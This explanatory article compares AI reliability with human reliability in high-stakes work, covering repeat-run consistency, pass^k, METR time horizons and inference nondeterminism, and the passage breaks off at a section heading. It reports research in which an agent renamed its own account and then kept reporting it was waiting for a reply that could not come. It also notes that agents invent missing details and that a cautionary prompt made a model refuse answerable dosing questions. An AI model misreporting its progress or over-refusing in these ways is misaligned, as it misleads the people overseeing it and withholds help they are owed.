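# Reliability standards for AI systems in high-stakes roles compared with human performance

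## What does it mean to call a worker or a machine reliable?

Reliability is the ability of a person or system to do a task correctly every time, under stated conditions and for a stated period. It matters most in high-stakes roles, such as pilot, reactor operator, doctor or driver, in which a single error can cause death, serious injury, large loss or grave injustice. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now candidates for some of this work. They outscore most people on many written tests but sometimes fail without warning on tasks people find trivial, and test scores alone do not show when that will happen.

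In the summer of 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six freely available AI systems to recommend antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with failing kidneys (*User Beware*, 2026). Each investigator also put the same questions to one of the systems three times, closing the browser between attempts. Some of the repeated answers matched exactly, but in the most extreme case the highest recommended daily dose was eleven times the lowest for the same patient, described in the same words. Newer models have since replaced those systems, and these were hard cases for which experts often give a range instead of a single number. Even so, an elevenfold spread is far wider than anything the investigators considered clinically acceptable.

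Such a spread is possible because a language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one according to those probabilities and adding it to the text. Shyr and colleagues (2025) point out in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* that the same question can therefore produce different answers even when the model and its settings stay the same. Operators can make the model take the most likely token each time, but this does not guarantee identical answers, because a shared server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batching changes how the arithmetic rounds. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this setting on two small open models in *Same Patient, Different Order*. Each prompt gave the same text 20 times out of 20 when the machine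 was handling no other requests, but with other traffic running, four of twelve test configurations gave more than one text.

Each attempt by a model at a task is a run. Variation between runs matters more when the model is an agent, because its actions can then vary as well as its answers. An agent works through software tools over many steps, using the text each tool returns to choose its next action. Bellibatlu and colleagues also had agents place orders in a test version of a hospital record system, running each task five times with identical inputs. On three of the tasks, one agent placed the patient's referral in four runs but failed to place it in the fifth, because it wrote a malformed request and repeated the mistake when it retried. The models were small, so the rates mean little for stronger ones, but a benchmark that ran each task only once would most likely have missed these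 failures.

### Right on average and right every time

Engineers use "reliability" to mean something more demanding than accuracy, which is the share of cases that a person or system gets right. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". Adams, in *RELIABILITY*, a short NASA explainer, measures it as the probability of performing without failure, and considers a reliability statement complete only when it gives that probability together with the intended function, the period and the conditions. The term can apply to hardware, software or a human being.

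Adams's worked example shows that two products with the same average life can differ in reliability. Two manufacturers each sell a product with an average life of 100 hours, to be used on a 10-hour mission. If the first manufacturer's product fails at a constant rate, it has a probability of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of surviving the mission. If the second's failures cluster around 100 hours, with a standard deviation of 40 hours, its probability of surviving is 98.8%. The first product would therefore fail in about eight times as many missions.

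Two workers who are each right 90% of the time can differ in the same way. The patterned worker always fails on the same tenth of cases, say prescriptions for children, and never on anything else. The random worker has a 10% chance of failing on any case. They can't be distinguished by a test that presents each case once. If each case is presented four times, the patterned worker is right all four times on 90% of cases, but the random worker on only $0.9^4$, or about 66%. An employer who knows the pattern can prevent the patterned worker's errors by sending children's prescriptions to someone else, but no way of sorting the cases will prevent the random worker's errors.

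Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, measures what a model can do, while pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, measures what it does dependably. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of simulated customer-service agents, because pass@k suits work such as programming, where an automatic check can pick out a good attempt from several. Pass@k does not suit work that allows only one attempt, such as giving a patient a dose of medicine.

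| | Patterned worker | Random worker |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@4 (at least one of four right) | 90% | 99.99% |
| Pass^4 (all four right) | 90% | 66% |
| Errors left after removing the worst tenth of cases | none | 10% |

Testers don't know an agent's true success rate, so they run each task n times, count the c successes, and estimate pass^k as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. They then average over tasks. If an agent succeeds on 8 of 10 runs, its developer can report either an estimated pass^4 of 70/210 (one third) or an estimated pass@4 of 100%, since any four of the runs must include a success.

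The patterned worker is the better hire only once someone has found the pattern. Until then, the same children get the wrong dose every time, and asking the worker again produces the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. The random worker's errors at least show up as disagreement between repeated answers. Hiring a second worker with the same training as the patterned one does not help either, because both fail on the same cases. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason.

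Both types of worker have counterparts among AI models. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, put 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen to eight models, five times each. Depending on the model, an average of 80.5% to 93.6% of the five answers to a question matched the model's most common answer, but that answer was correct on only 44.8% to 62.2% of questions. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, was right on 54.8%. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* scored models three times on each of 54 medical cases. GPT-5.1 was closer to the random worker. Its average was unremarkable, but its scores on the same case varied by far the most, by up to 11 points out of 15.

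Most AI agents seem to fail partly in patterns and partly by chance. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. In 83% of the sets, the runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So a good deal of agent failure follows patterns that somebody could in principle map, but a sizeable remainder looks like chance.

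### Why long tasks are harder

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, and a single error fails the whole task, then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) works through this calculation. At 99% per step, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37%, and a 1,000-step task almost never. At 99.9% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. To complete 100-step tasks correctly 99 times in 100, an agent can err only about once in 10,000 steps.

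*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. An agent's chance of finishing a task drops below one half at 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, but only at about 690 steps if it does so 99.9% of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show up on an ordinary test, lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

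Agents sometimes notice and repair a mistake, so the formula underestimates their reliability. Their errors also depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It would make no sense to score those turns as 81 independent trials. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and says that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly.

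Researchers disagree more about whether the risk of failure stays constant as a task goes on. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that it does, so that each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Under that model, the tasks an agent can complete 80% of the time are only about a third as long as its half-life. Later curve-fitting suggested that the risk falls as a task proceeds, and Ord changed position in 2026. Zhao shows that the curves cannot establish whether the risk falls within each task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, produces the same overall curve, because at great lengths only the easy ones still succeed. In Zhao's experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps that both versions shared, apparently largely because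 the longer version came with longer lists to consult. Per-step accuracy is therefore not a fixed property of a model, and a calculation such as 0.99 to the hundredth power gives only a rough guide to success over 100 steps.

### Four aspects of reliability

The engineering definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known range of demands and stated conditions. For AI agents, all three are unsettled. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may meet any web page or instruction, and the software around it keeps changing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore formalised four narrower aspects that testers can measure now, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and industrial process control.

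Consistency means giving the same quality of result when a task is repeated. Flight-control software and reactor shutdown systems have to execute identically each time. An airline's refund agent that approves a request three times and refuses the identical request twice is inconsistent, whatever the policy says. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency on each task as $(2p-1)^2$, where p is the success rate over repeated runs. The patterned worker scores 1 and the random worker scores 0.64. A worker who is always wrong also scores 1, so the measure is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it.

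A system is robust if it performs just as well when wording, inputs or surroundings change in ways that should not matter. Aircraft makers test sensors in extreme temperatures and vibration for this reason. An equivalent test for a software travel agent might be whether it treats "Friday AM" the same as "Friday morning".

Predictability is how well one can tell, in advance or from the system's stated confidence, which cases will go wrong. To predict failures, nuclear engineers list the ways a plant can fail and estimate a probability for each. With language models, much of the interest is in calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Calibration alone is not enough, because the random worker could attach "90% sure" to every case and be perfectly calibrated,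 and a supervisor would have no idea which cases to check. The supervisor needs confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones. In the painkiller test, Kousar and colleagues found only modest differences in confidence between right and wrong answers.

The fourth aspect is the severity of failures, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety in a deliberately narrow sense. Two filing agents may each complete 80% of their tasks, but nobody would treat them as interchangeable if one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder and the other occasionally deletes a shared drive. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall score because an average would hide a rare disaster among many harmless days.

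Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how dependable they are. Critics expect greater capability to bring reliability with it, and Rabanser and colleagues concede that a system that never erred would not need this analysis. They reply that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks.

### Errors per what?

An error rate needs a denominator. Specialists in human error usually use opportunities, so a human error probability is the number of errors people make on a task divided by the number of chances they had to make one. Rates in aviation are often per hour, and those in road safety are per mile. Electropedia allows time, operating cycles or distance, provided the unit is clear.

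Which of two workers or machines looks more reliable can depend on whether errors are counted per task, per hour or per mile. Suppose a clerk and a model each make one error per 1,000 forms, but the clerk completes 10 forms an hour and the model completes 1,000. An applicant faces the same risk of error with either. The clerk makes an error about once in 100 hours, however, and the model makes one every hour on average, so whoever corrects the errors gets a hundred times as many per hour from the model. Similarly, if two drivers each crash once in 100,000 hours, the one who averages 60 miles an hour on motorways crashes every 6 million miles, and the one who averages 15 in town crashes every 1.5 million, so a comparison per mile partly measures speed. The size of the task also matters. If errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, an agent with a 1% error rate per step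 fails about 63% of hundred-step tasks.

The comparison must also use the same definition of error for both sides. In the painkiller test, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly approved 22.8% of forbidden doses. When Kousar and colleagues added a reminder to check the dose, the timing and any missing information, wrong approvals fell to zero, which would be a perfect score if only dangerous approvals counted as errors. But accuracy also fell, from 62.2% to 30.9%, which is worse than answering yes to everything, because the model now treated many answerable questions as unanswerable.

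Reliability also depends on the conditions of the work. A human benchmark is the human error or accident rate to which a machine is compared, and it has to specify which people and in what circumstances. "Doctors" is too vague, because a specialist with an hour to spare and a junior doctor at the end of a night shift are different benchmarks. A machine's operating conditions are the stated range of situations in which it is approved to work. Its safety case, the structured argument with evidence that it is safe enough for a stated use, applies only within those conditions. If a model passes the hardest tenth of its cases to a human colleague, its error rate will fall, and the colleague, who now sees little else, will probably have a higher one, even if neither has changed in skill.

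## How often do current language models fail, and on what?

The best current model gets about one in 45 deliberately awkward one-minute questions wrong. Agents that work over many steps still succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. The strongest public models succeed about half the time on software jobs that would take a skilled person 27 hours. These figures come from three projects that tested different models on different work, so averaging them into one error rate would be meaningless.

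### Easy questions, asked many times

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer in about a minute. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that aren't steaming, and in another, list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A little over half the prompts include an image, and the rest are text puzzles such as reordering a string or tracking where an object has moved. The models had no tools, so they could not count letters with a short program.

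The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change names, layout or the order of clauses but call for the same skill. Every model answered every prompt six times. From those runs Kelly and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would be right on all 16 draws if it answered each of a family's four prompts four times. If $c_j$ is the number of correct runs out of six on prompt $j$, the family's score is

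$$\text{family pass}^4=\prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{c_j}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

Occasional errors lower this score sharply. A model that answers correctly on all 24 runs of a family scores 1. A single wrong answer cuts the score to 5/15, or one third, and a second wrong answer on the same prompt cuts it to 1/15.

| Model | Right on a single run | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Right on all 16 draws in a family |
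|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 89.4% | 79.2% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.6% | 92.2% | 73.1% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the family score, although each solved at least one prompt in every family. The exam comes from Google, and a Gemini model graded the answers, but OpenAI's models ranked first and second.

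If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a 2.2% error rate would give it 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few prompts, which it gets wrong nearly every time. It resembles the patterned worker of the previous section, who always fails on the same cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, is closer to the random worker. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts with mixed results.

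An employer can work around a model's failures only after finding a pattern in them, and the exam's results suggest that such patterns are hard to find. When one of the top 12 models failed a prompt, it usually passed the others in the same family, whereas a model that lacked a skill, such as counting overlapping objects, should fail those too. In 61% to 85% of the families with any failed run, depending on the model, it answered the other three prompts correctly on all six runs. Family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than they would have been if failures on the four prompts were unrelated. Success on three similar questions is therefore weak evidence about the fourth, and a rule such as "send all the counting questions to a person" would divert many questions that the model gets right.

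Different models tend to fail on the same prompt. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one of the four prompts, with 78 wrong runs out of 108. The other three prompts produced 11 wrong runs in total. A mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, but Kelly and colleagues had checked that family by hand. They also had another AI model audit all the failures, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly right. Most of the shared failures are therefore probably real, which makes it harder to catch one model's errors by asking a second.

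### What the wrong answers look like

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). The share is high partly because many of the prompts contain images, but images are also harder for the models. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on families with images. An AI model sorted the errors by cause, so the percentages are approximate, though a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases.

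In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such errors are hard to spot without redoing the task. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known puzzle even though the examiners had changed a key condition. The smallest models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

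Few of these failures were obvious, since 95% of the failed runs ended in a wrong answer and only 3% in a refusal. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether a user could take hedging as a sign of a wrong answer.

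Reliability also depends on how much reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which operators can choose. When Kelly and colleagues turned this setting down from high to low on Gemini 4 Carbon, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's overall family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A company that lowers the setting to save money is therefore using a noticeably less reliable model under the same name.

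To find blind spots, the examiners kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong at least once in four attempts. These percentages are therefore not failure rates for everyday questions. Models presumably do better on easy questions that did not go through this selection.

### How people did on the same exam

Kelly and colleagues had four human raters answer each of the 315 candidate seed prompts. The raters worked at their own pace and could use pen and paper, but not calculators or web searches. They were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four raters had solved, along with others that had flaws. On the remaining 136 seeds, individual raters were right 90.8% of the time, but all four were right on only 86 seeds.

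Twelve of the 18 models scored above the human score of 90.8% on a single run. The exam therefore does not show that people are more accurate than current models, even though it emphasises questions that people find easy. The comparison is biased in both directions, because dropping prompts that two or more raters got wrong raises the human score, while keeping only prompts that a model had previously got wrong lowers the models' scores. The models' scores also cover the variants, which no rater tried.

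The human results are even weaker evidence about consistency. Four different people answered each seed once, so the number of seeds that all four got right (86) depends on differences between people as well as on lapses of attention. No one answered the same prompt twice, so the results don't show whether a careful rater would get it right four times out of four or make the same slip each time. The human figure of 86 out of 136, or 63%, is therefore not comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.5% for four correct runs in four.

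Across the exam's 19 kinds of task, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do better on the tasks where people did worse. Raters did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. They did well on counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. The raters made ordinary mistakes. Three of the four named a real treaty when asked about an event that had never happened, and three of the four added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

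How the examiners chose prompts may exaggerate this reversal. A question writer probably needed a fairly difficult puzzle to make a model fail at logic, and such a puzzle would also catch more people, whereas a plain picture of mugs was enough to make a model fail at counting. The human figures also cover all 315 candidate seeds, while the model figures cover only the final 136. A second comparison partly avoids both problems. Among the retained seeds, the models did no better on those that all four raters solved (89% correct) than on those that three solved (93%). How easy a question looks to a person, which is all most people have to go on, is thus a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

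### Agents on longer tasks

An agent that misreads one page may act on the mistake for the rest of its task. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of agent tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. The second was 26 of the 50 tasks from τ-bench's simulated airline desk. They excluded the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

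Each agent attempted every task five times. Rabanser and colleagues then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its confidence. Where possible, the researchers had the models always choose the most likely next token, so agents in ordinary use may vary more between attempts than these did.

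The study measures outcome consistency by averaging the per-task score from the previous section, $(2p-1)^2$, over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An earlier version of the study used a formula that in practice gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, which made the agents look more erratic than they were. The final version corrects this error.

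Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online results table, lists outcome consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Even a score of 0.87 implies that an agent succeeds on some runs and fails on others for between 14% and 20% of tasks, depending on how the runs split. The least accurate agent, which is right only 16.7% of the time, scores 0.80 because it fails consistently.

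Newer models did state confidence levels closer to their actual success rates, and they broke fewer rules, such as the airline's requirement to check a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some still had trouble when the same instruction was worded differently.

Consistency and discrimination both improved little. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. It is the percentage of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent gave the success the higher confidence, so guessing would score 50%. The most accurate agent on the tracker, right 80% of the time, scored 54%. Its operator could estimate how many tasks would go wrong but would have almost no idea which ones. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser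 and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have more ways of tackling a task.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) sorts the agent failures reported in 27 papers into six groups. Agents call the wrong tool or give it the wrong values. They make plans that meet each condition separately but not all of them together, and they lose track of the goal as a task gets longer. Teams of agents miscommunicate. Agents also act unsafely when instructions are hostile or incomplete, for instance by inventing a missing detail instead of asking for it. The sixth group is faults in the tests themselves, such as questions that had leaked into training data. Many of the papers tested models that are now old, so the groups are more useful than the papers' failure rates.

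### Small gains or rapid ones?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only "small improvements in reliability". The First Exam suggests much larger improvements. GPT-5.5 was right on all 16 draws in 51.7% of families, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 92.4%. Google's score rose from 43.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to 80.5% with Gemini 4 Carbon.

Much of the difference could be because the Princeton tracker covers older models. Its newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rises just described start from two of these models, so the Princeton results stop roughly where the First Exam's steepest gains begin. The tracker has no scores for GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

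The selection of prompts also inflates the exam's gains. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were on the panel whose failures determined which prompts were kept, which lowers their scores relative to later models. But selection cannot explain all of the gains, because the family score rose from 49.7% to 73.7% between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2, neither of which was on the panel.

The measures also differ, because a family score rises whenever accuracy rises, whereas Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and 12 of the 15 agents already exceed 0.9 on robustness, so a third of the score has little room to rise. Still, the exam shows gains in consistency as well as accuracy. A rough measure of inconsistency is the gap between the share of prompts a model gets right at least once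 in four runs and the share it gets right every time. That gap was 10.2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. For the two Gemini models, it fell from 19.1 to 3.2.

Critics object that models will become reliable once they are capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep writing harder tests, so that agents stay well short of the near-perfect accuracy at which this objection would hold. On the tracker, two agents that are each right about 50% of the time differ in outcome consistency, scoring 0.55 and 0.67. But the critics now have a good case on short questions, where the best model's run-to-run variation almost disappeared as its accuracy approached 100%. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary.

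Gains may be smaller on longer tasks. In the Princeton study, they were moderate on the structured airline tasks and barely visible on the more open-ended GAIA. Running the same tests on current models would show whether agents have since caught up.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR measures how difficult a task can be before an agent becomes too likely to fail. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. METR then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty in human hours, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

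In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, based on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had warned in May that its older set could not give dependable figures above 16 hours.

A 50% success rate is far too low for a high-stakes role. METR also calculates time horizons at 80% success, but not at 99%, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If a bug made one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent would score 99%.

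Ord's half-life model from the previous section, in which the risk of failure (the hazard) stays constant, offers a way to calculate what METR does not measure. Under it, an agent with a 50% horizon of $h$ succeeds on a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$, and the task length at which it succeeds with probability $q$ is

$$t_q=h\,\frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The horizon at 99% success ($q=0.99$) is about 0.0145 times the horizon at 50%, so a 27-hour horizon shrinks to about 23 minutes. At 99.9%, it is a little over two minutes.

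### Does the 23-minute figure hold up?

METR's results for GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, are hard to reconcile with a constant hazard shared by all tasks. For tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the formula gives a success rate of 40% to 63% per run. Six runs of the same task should then all succeed or all fail only 3% to 7% of the time. But GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks and failed on every run for another third. Whether a run succeeded therefore depended mostly on whether GPT-5 could do that task at all.

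In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted a revised model in which the hazard changes over the course of a task. The success rate on a task of length $t$ is $2^{-(t/h)^k}$, where $h$ is the task length at which the success rate is 50%. The hazard is constant when $k$ is 1 and falls as the task proceeds when $k$ is below 1. Every AI model in the data had a $k$ below 1, mostly near 0.6, and people had a $k$ of about 0.37. For a given $h$, a lower $k$ means more success on tasks longer than $h$ but less on shorter ones, so it reduces the length of task that can be completed at the high success rates dependable work requires. Applying these values to a 27-hour horizon gives the following results.

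| Assumed curve | Task length at 80% success | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ($k=1$) | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling hazard, typical AI agent ($k=0.6$) | 4.1 hours | 84 seconds |
| Falling hazard, people ($k=0.37$) | 1.3 hours | 1 second |

The last row can't be right, because someone who can complete half of all 27-hour software tasks doesn't become undependable after one second. The human data probably mix tasks that suited the person attempting them with tasks that didn't, and Zhao found that this kind of mixing can make a constant risk look like a falling one. The same objection applies to the 84 seconds, since a low $k$ may reflect variety among the tasks more than anything that happens while an agent works.

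METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's revised one, and Ord says it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. If that ratio applies here, the 84-second horizon becomes 28 minutes, and the original 23 minutes falls near the top of the range between them. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and the choice of curve alone is enough to justify that description.

The First Exam offers a rough check outside software. Under a constant hazard, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete a one-minute task 99.96% of the time. The best model on the exam scored 97.8%, making about 50 times as many errors as predicted. The comparison is biased against the formula because the examiners picked questions that models get wrong, and many of the questions involve pictures. Even so, it shows that applying a horizon measured on software to other kinds of work would be unwise.

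METR gives similar warnings. It expects horizons to differ enormously between fields. It also timed people who were new to each project, so a 27-hour task might take an experienced insider much less time. Agents have done worse on messy tasks, and worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. The November tests included some work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

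*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections of METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own research work. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from Naam's use of a general capability index to estimate horizons for newer models, and the companies' tasks also differ from METR's. But a gap that large is hard to explain by the projection alone, and it is consistent with METR's own findings on messy work.

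## Why do language models err suddenly while sounding fluent?

Language models make sudden errors for several reasons, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others. Some errors come from randomness in how the model picks words, which an operator can remove or average out. Others come from training, such as a tendency to guess, and recur no matter how often the question is repeated. Whatever the cause, a wrong answer usually sounds as assured as a right one, because models learn grammar and tone far more easily than isolated facts.

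### Chance in the choice of words

Because tokens are drawn at random, as described in the first section, the same question can lead to different chains of reasoning. This matters more when the probabilities are widely spread. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because almost all the probability falls on the right date. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

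Switching off sampling, so that the model always picks the most likely token, makes its answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. For example, if at one point in a problem a model gives a sound method a 70% probability and a faulty one 30%, it solves the problem in about 70% of runs with sampling and in all runs without it. If the probabilities are reversed on another problem, it solves that one in about 30% of runs with sampling and in none without it. Switching off sampling therefore makes the model less like the random worker in the first section and more like the patterned worker.

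### Same question, different arithmetic

Some variation remains even with sampling off, because computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

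The order of the additions changes mainly because the software splits long sums differently depending on how many requests the server is processing together. Many engineers had attributed the changes to the unpredictable times at which a graphics processor's many cores finish their work. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He showed that this was not the main reason. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor gave exactly the same result every time.

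Tiny rounding differences can change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times with sampling off, and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so they differ only in wording. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, small rounding differences near the start can lead to different chains of reasoning and change how often the model is right.

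This source of variation has a known fix. When He used software that adds numbers in the same order however busy the server is, all 1,000 texts were identical. The software was slower, taking 42 seconds on a test job that had previously taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, a program for running language models on servers.

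A repeatable system gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same input, which would help an accident investigator replay a failure. But its answer could still change if the input is worded or ordered differently. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews studies in which models changed their answers when researchers reordered the information or rephrased a question without altering its logic. A doctor who enters the same symptoms in a different order could therefore get different advice, even from a perfectly repeatable system.

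### The pull of a familiar question

In a well-known puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each sets off along an edge in a random direction. They avoid a head-on collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle so that all the ants go clockwise and cannot collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still answered 3/4. One response explicitly treated "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", which restored the original puzzle.

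The researchers made 149 such variants of 25 classic puzzles and tested 11 models. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants.

| Model | Correct on altered puzzles |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 29.5% |

Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then used a longer prompt to tell these models to read the problem twice, check the answer and avoid memorised solutions. Scores rose by about 5 to 10 percentage points, so careless instructions could explain only some of the errors.

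A likely explanation is that a famous puzzle appears many times in the training text, nearly always followed by the same solution. Song and colleagues cite research that attributes such errors to training on next-token prediction, which favours completing a common pattern over working through the case at hand. In medicine, the equivalent would be a patient who fits a textbook description except for one detail that changes the treatment.

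The scores probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. "Randomly pick the clockwise direction" is odd enough that a person might take it for a misprint. Some of the answer key is debatable too. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river without getting its fur wet, and the accepted explanation is that the dog is bald. The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models also date from October 2024 to May 2025. Newer models still sometimes make this kind of error, but it caused only a small share of the failures on Humanity's First Exam, described in the previous section.

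### How early slips spread

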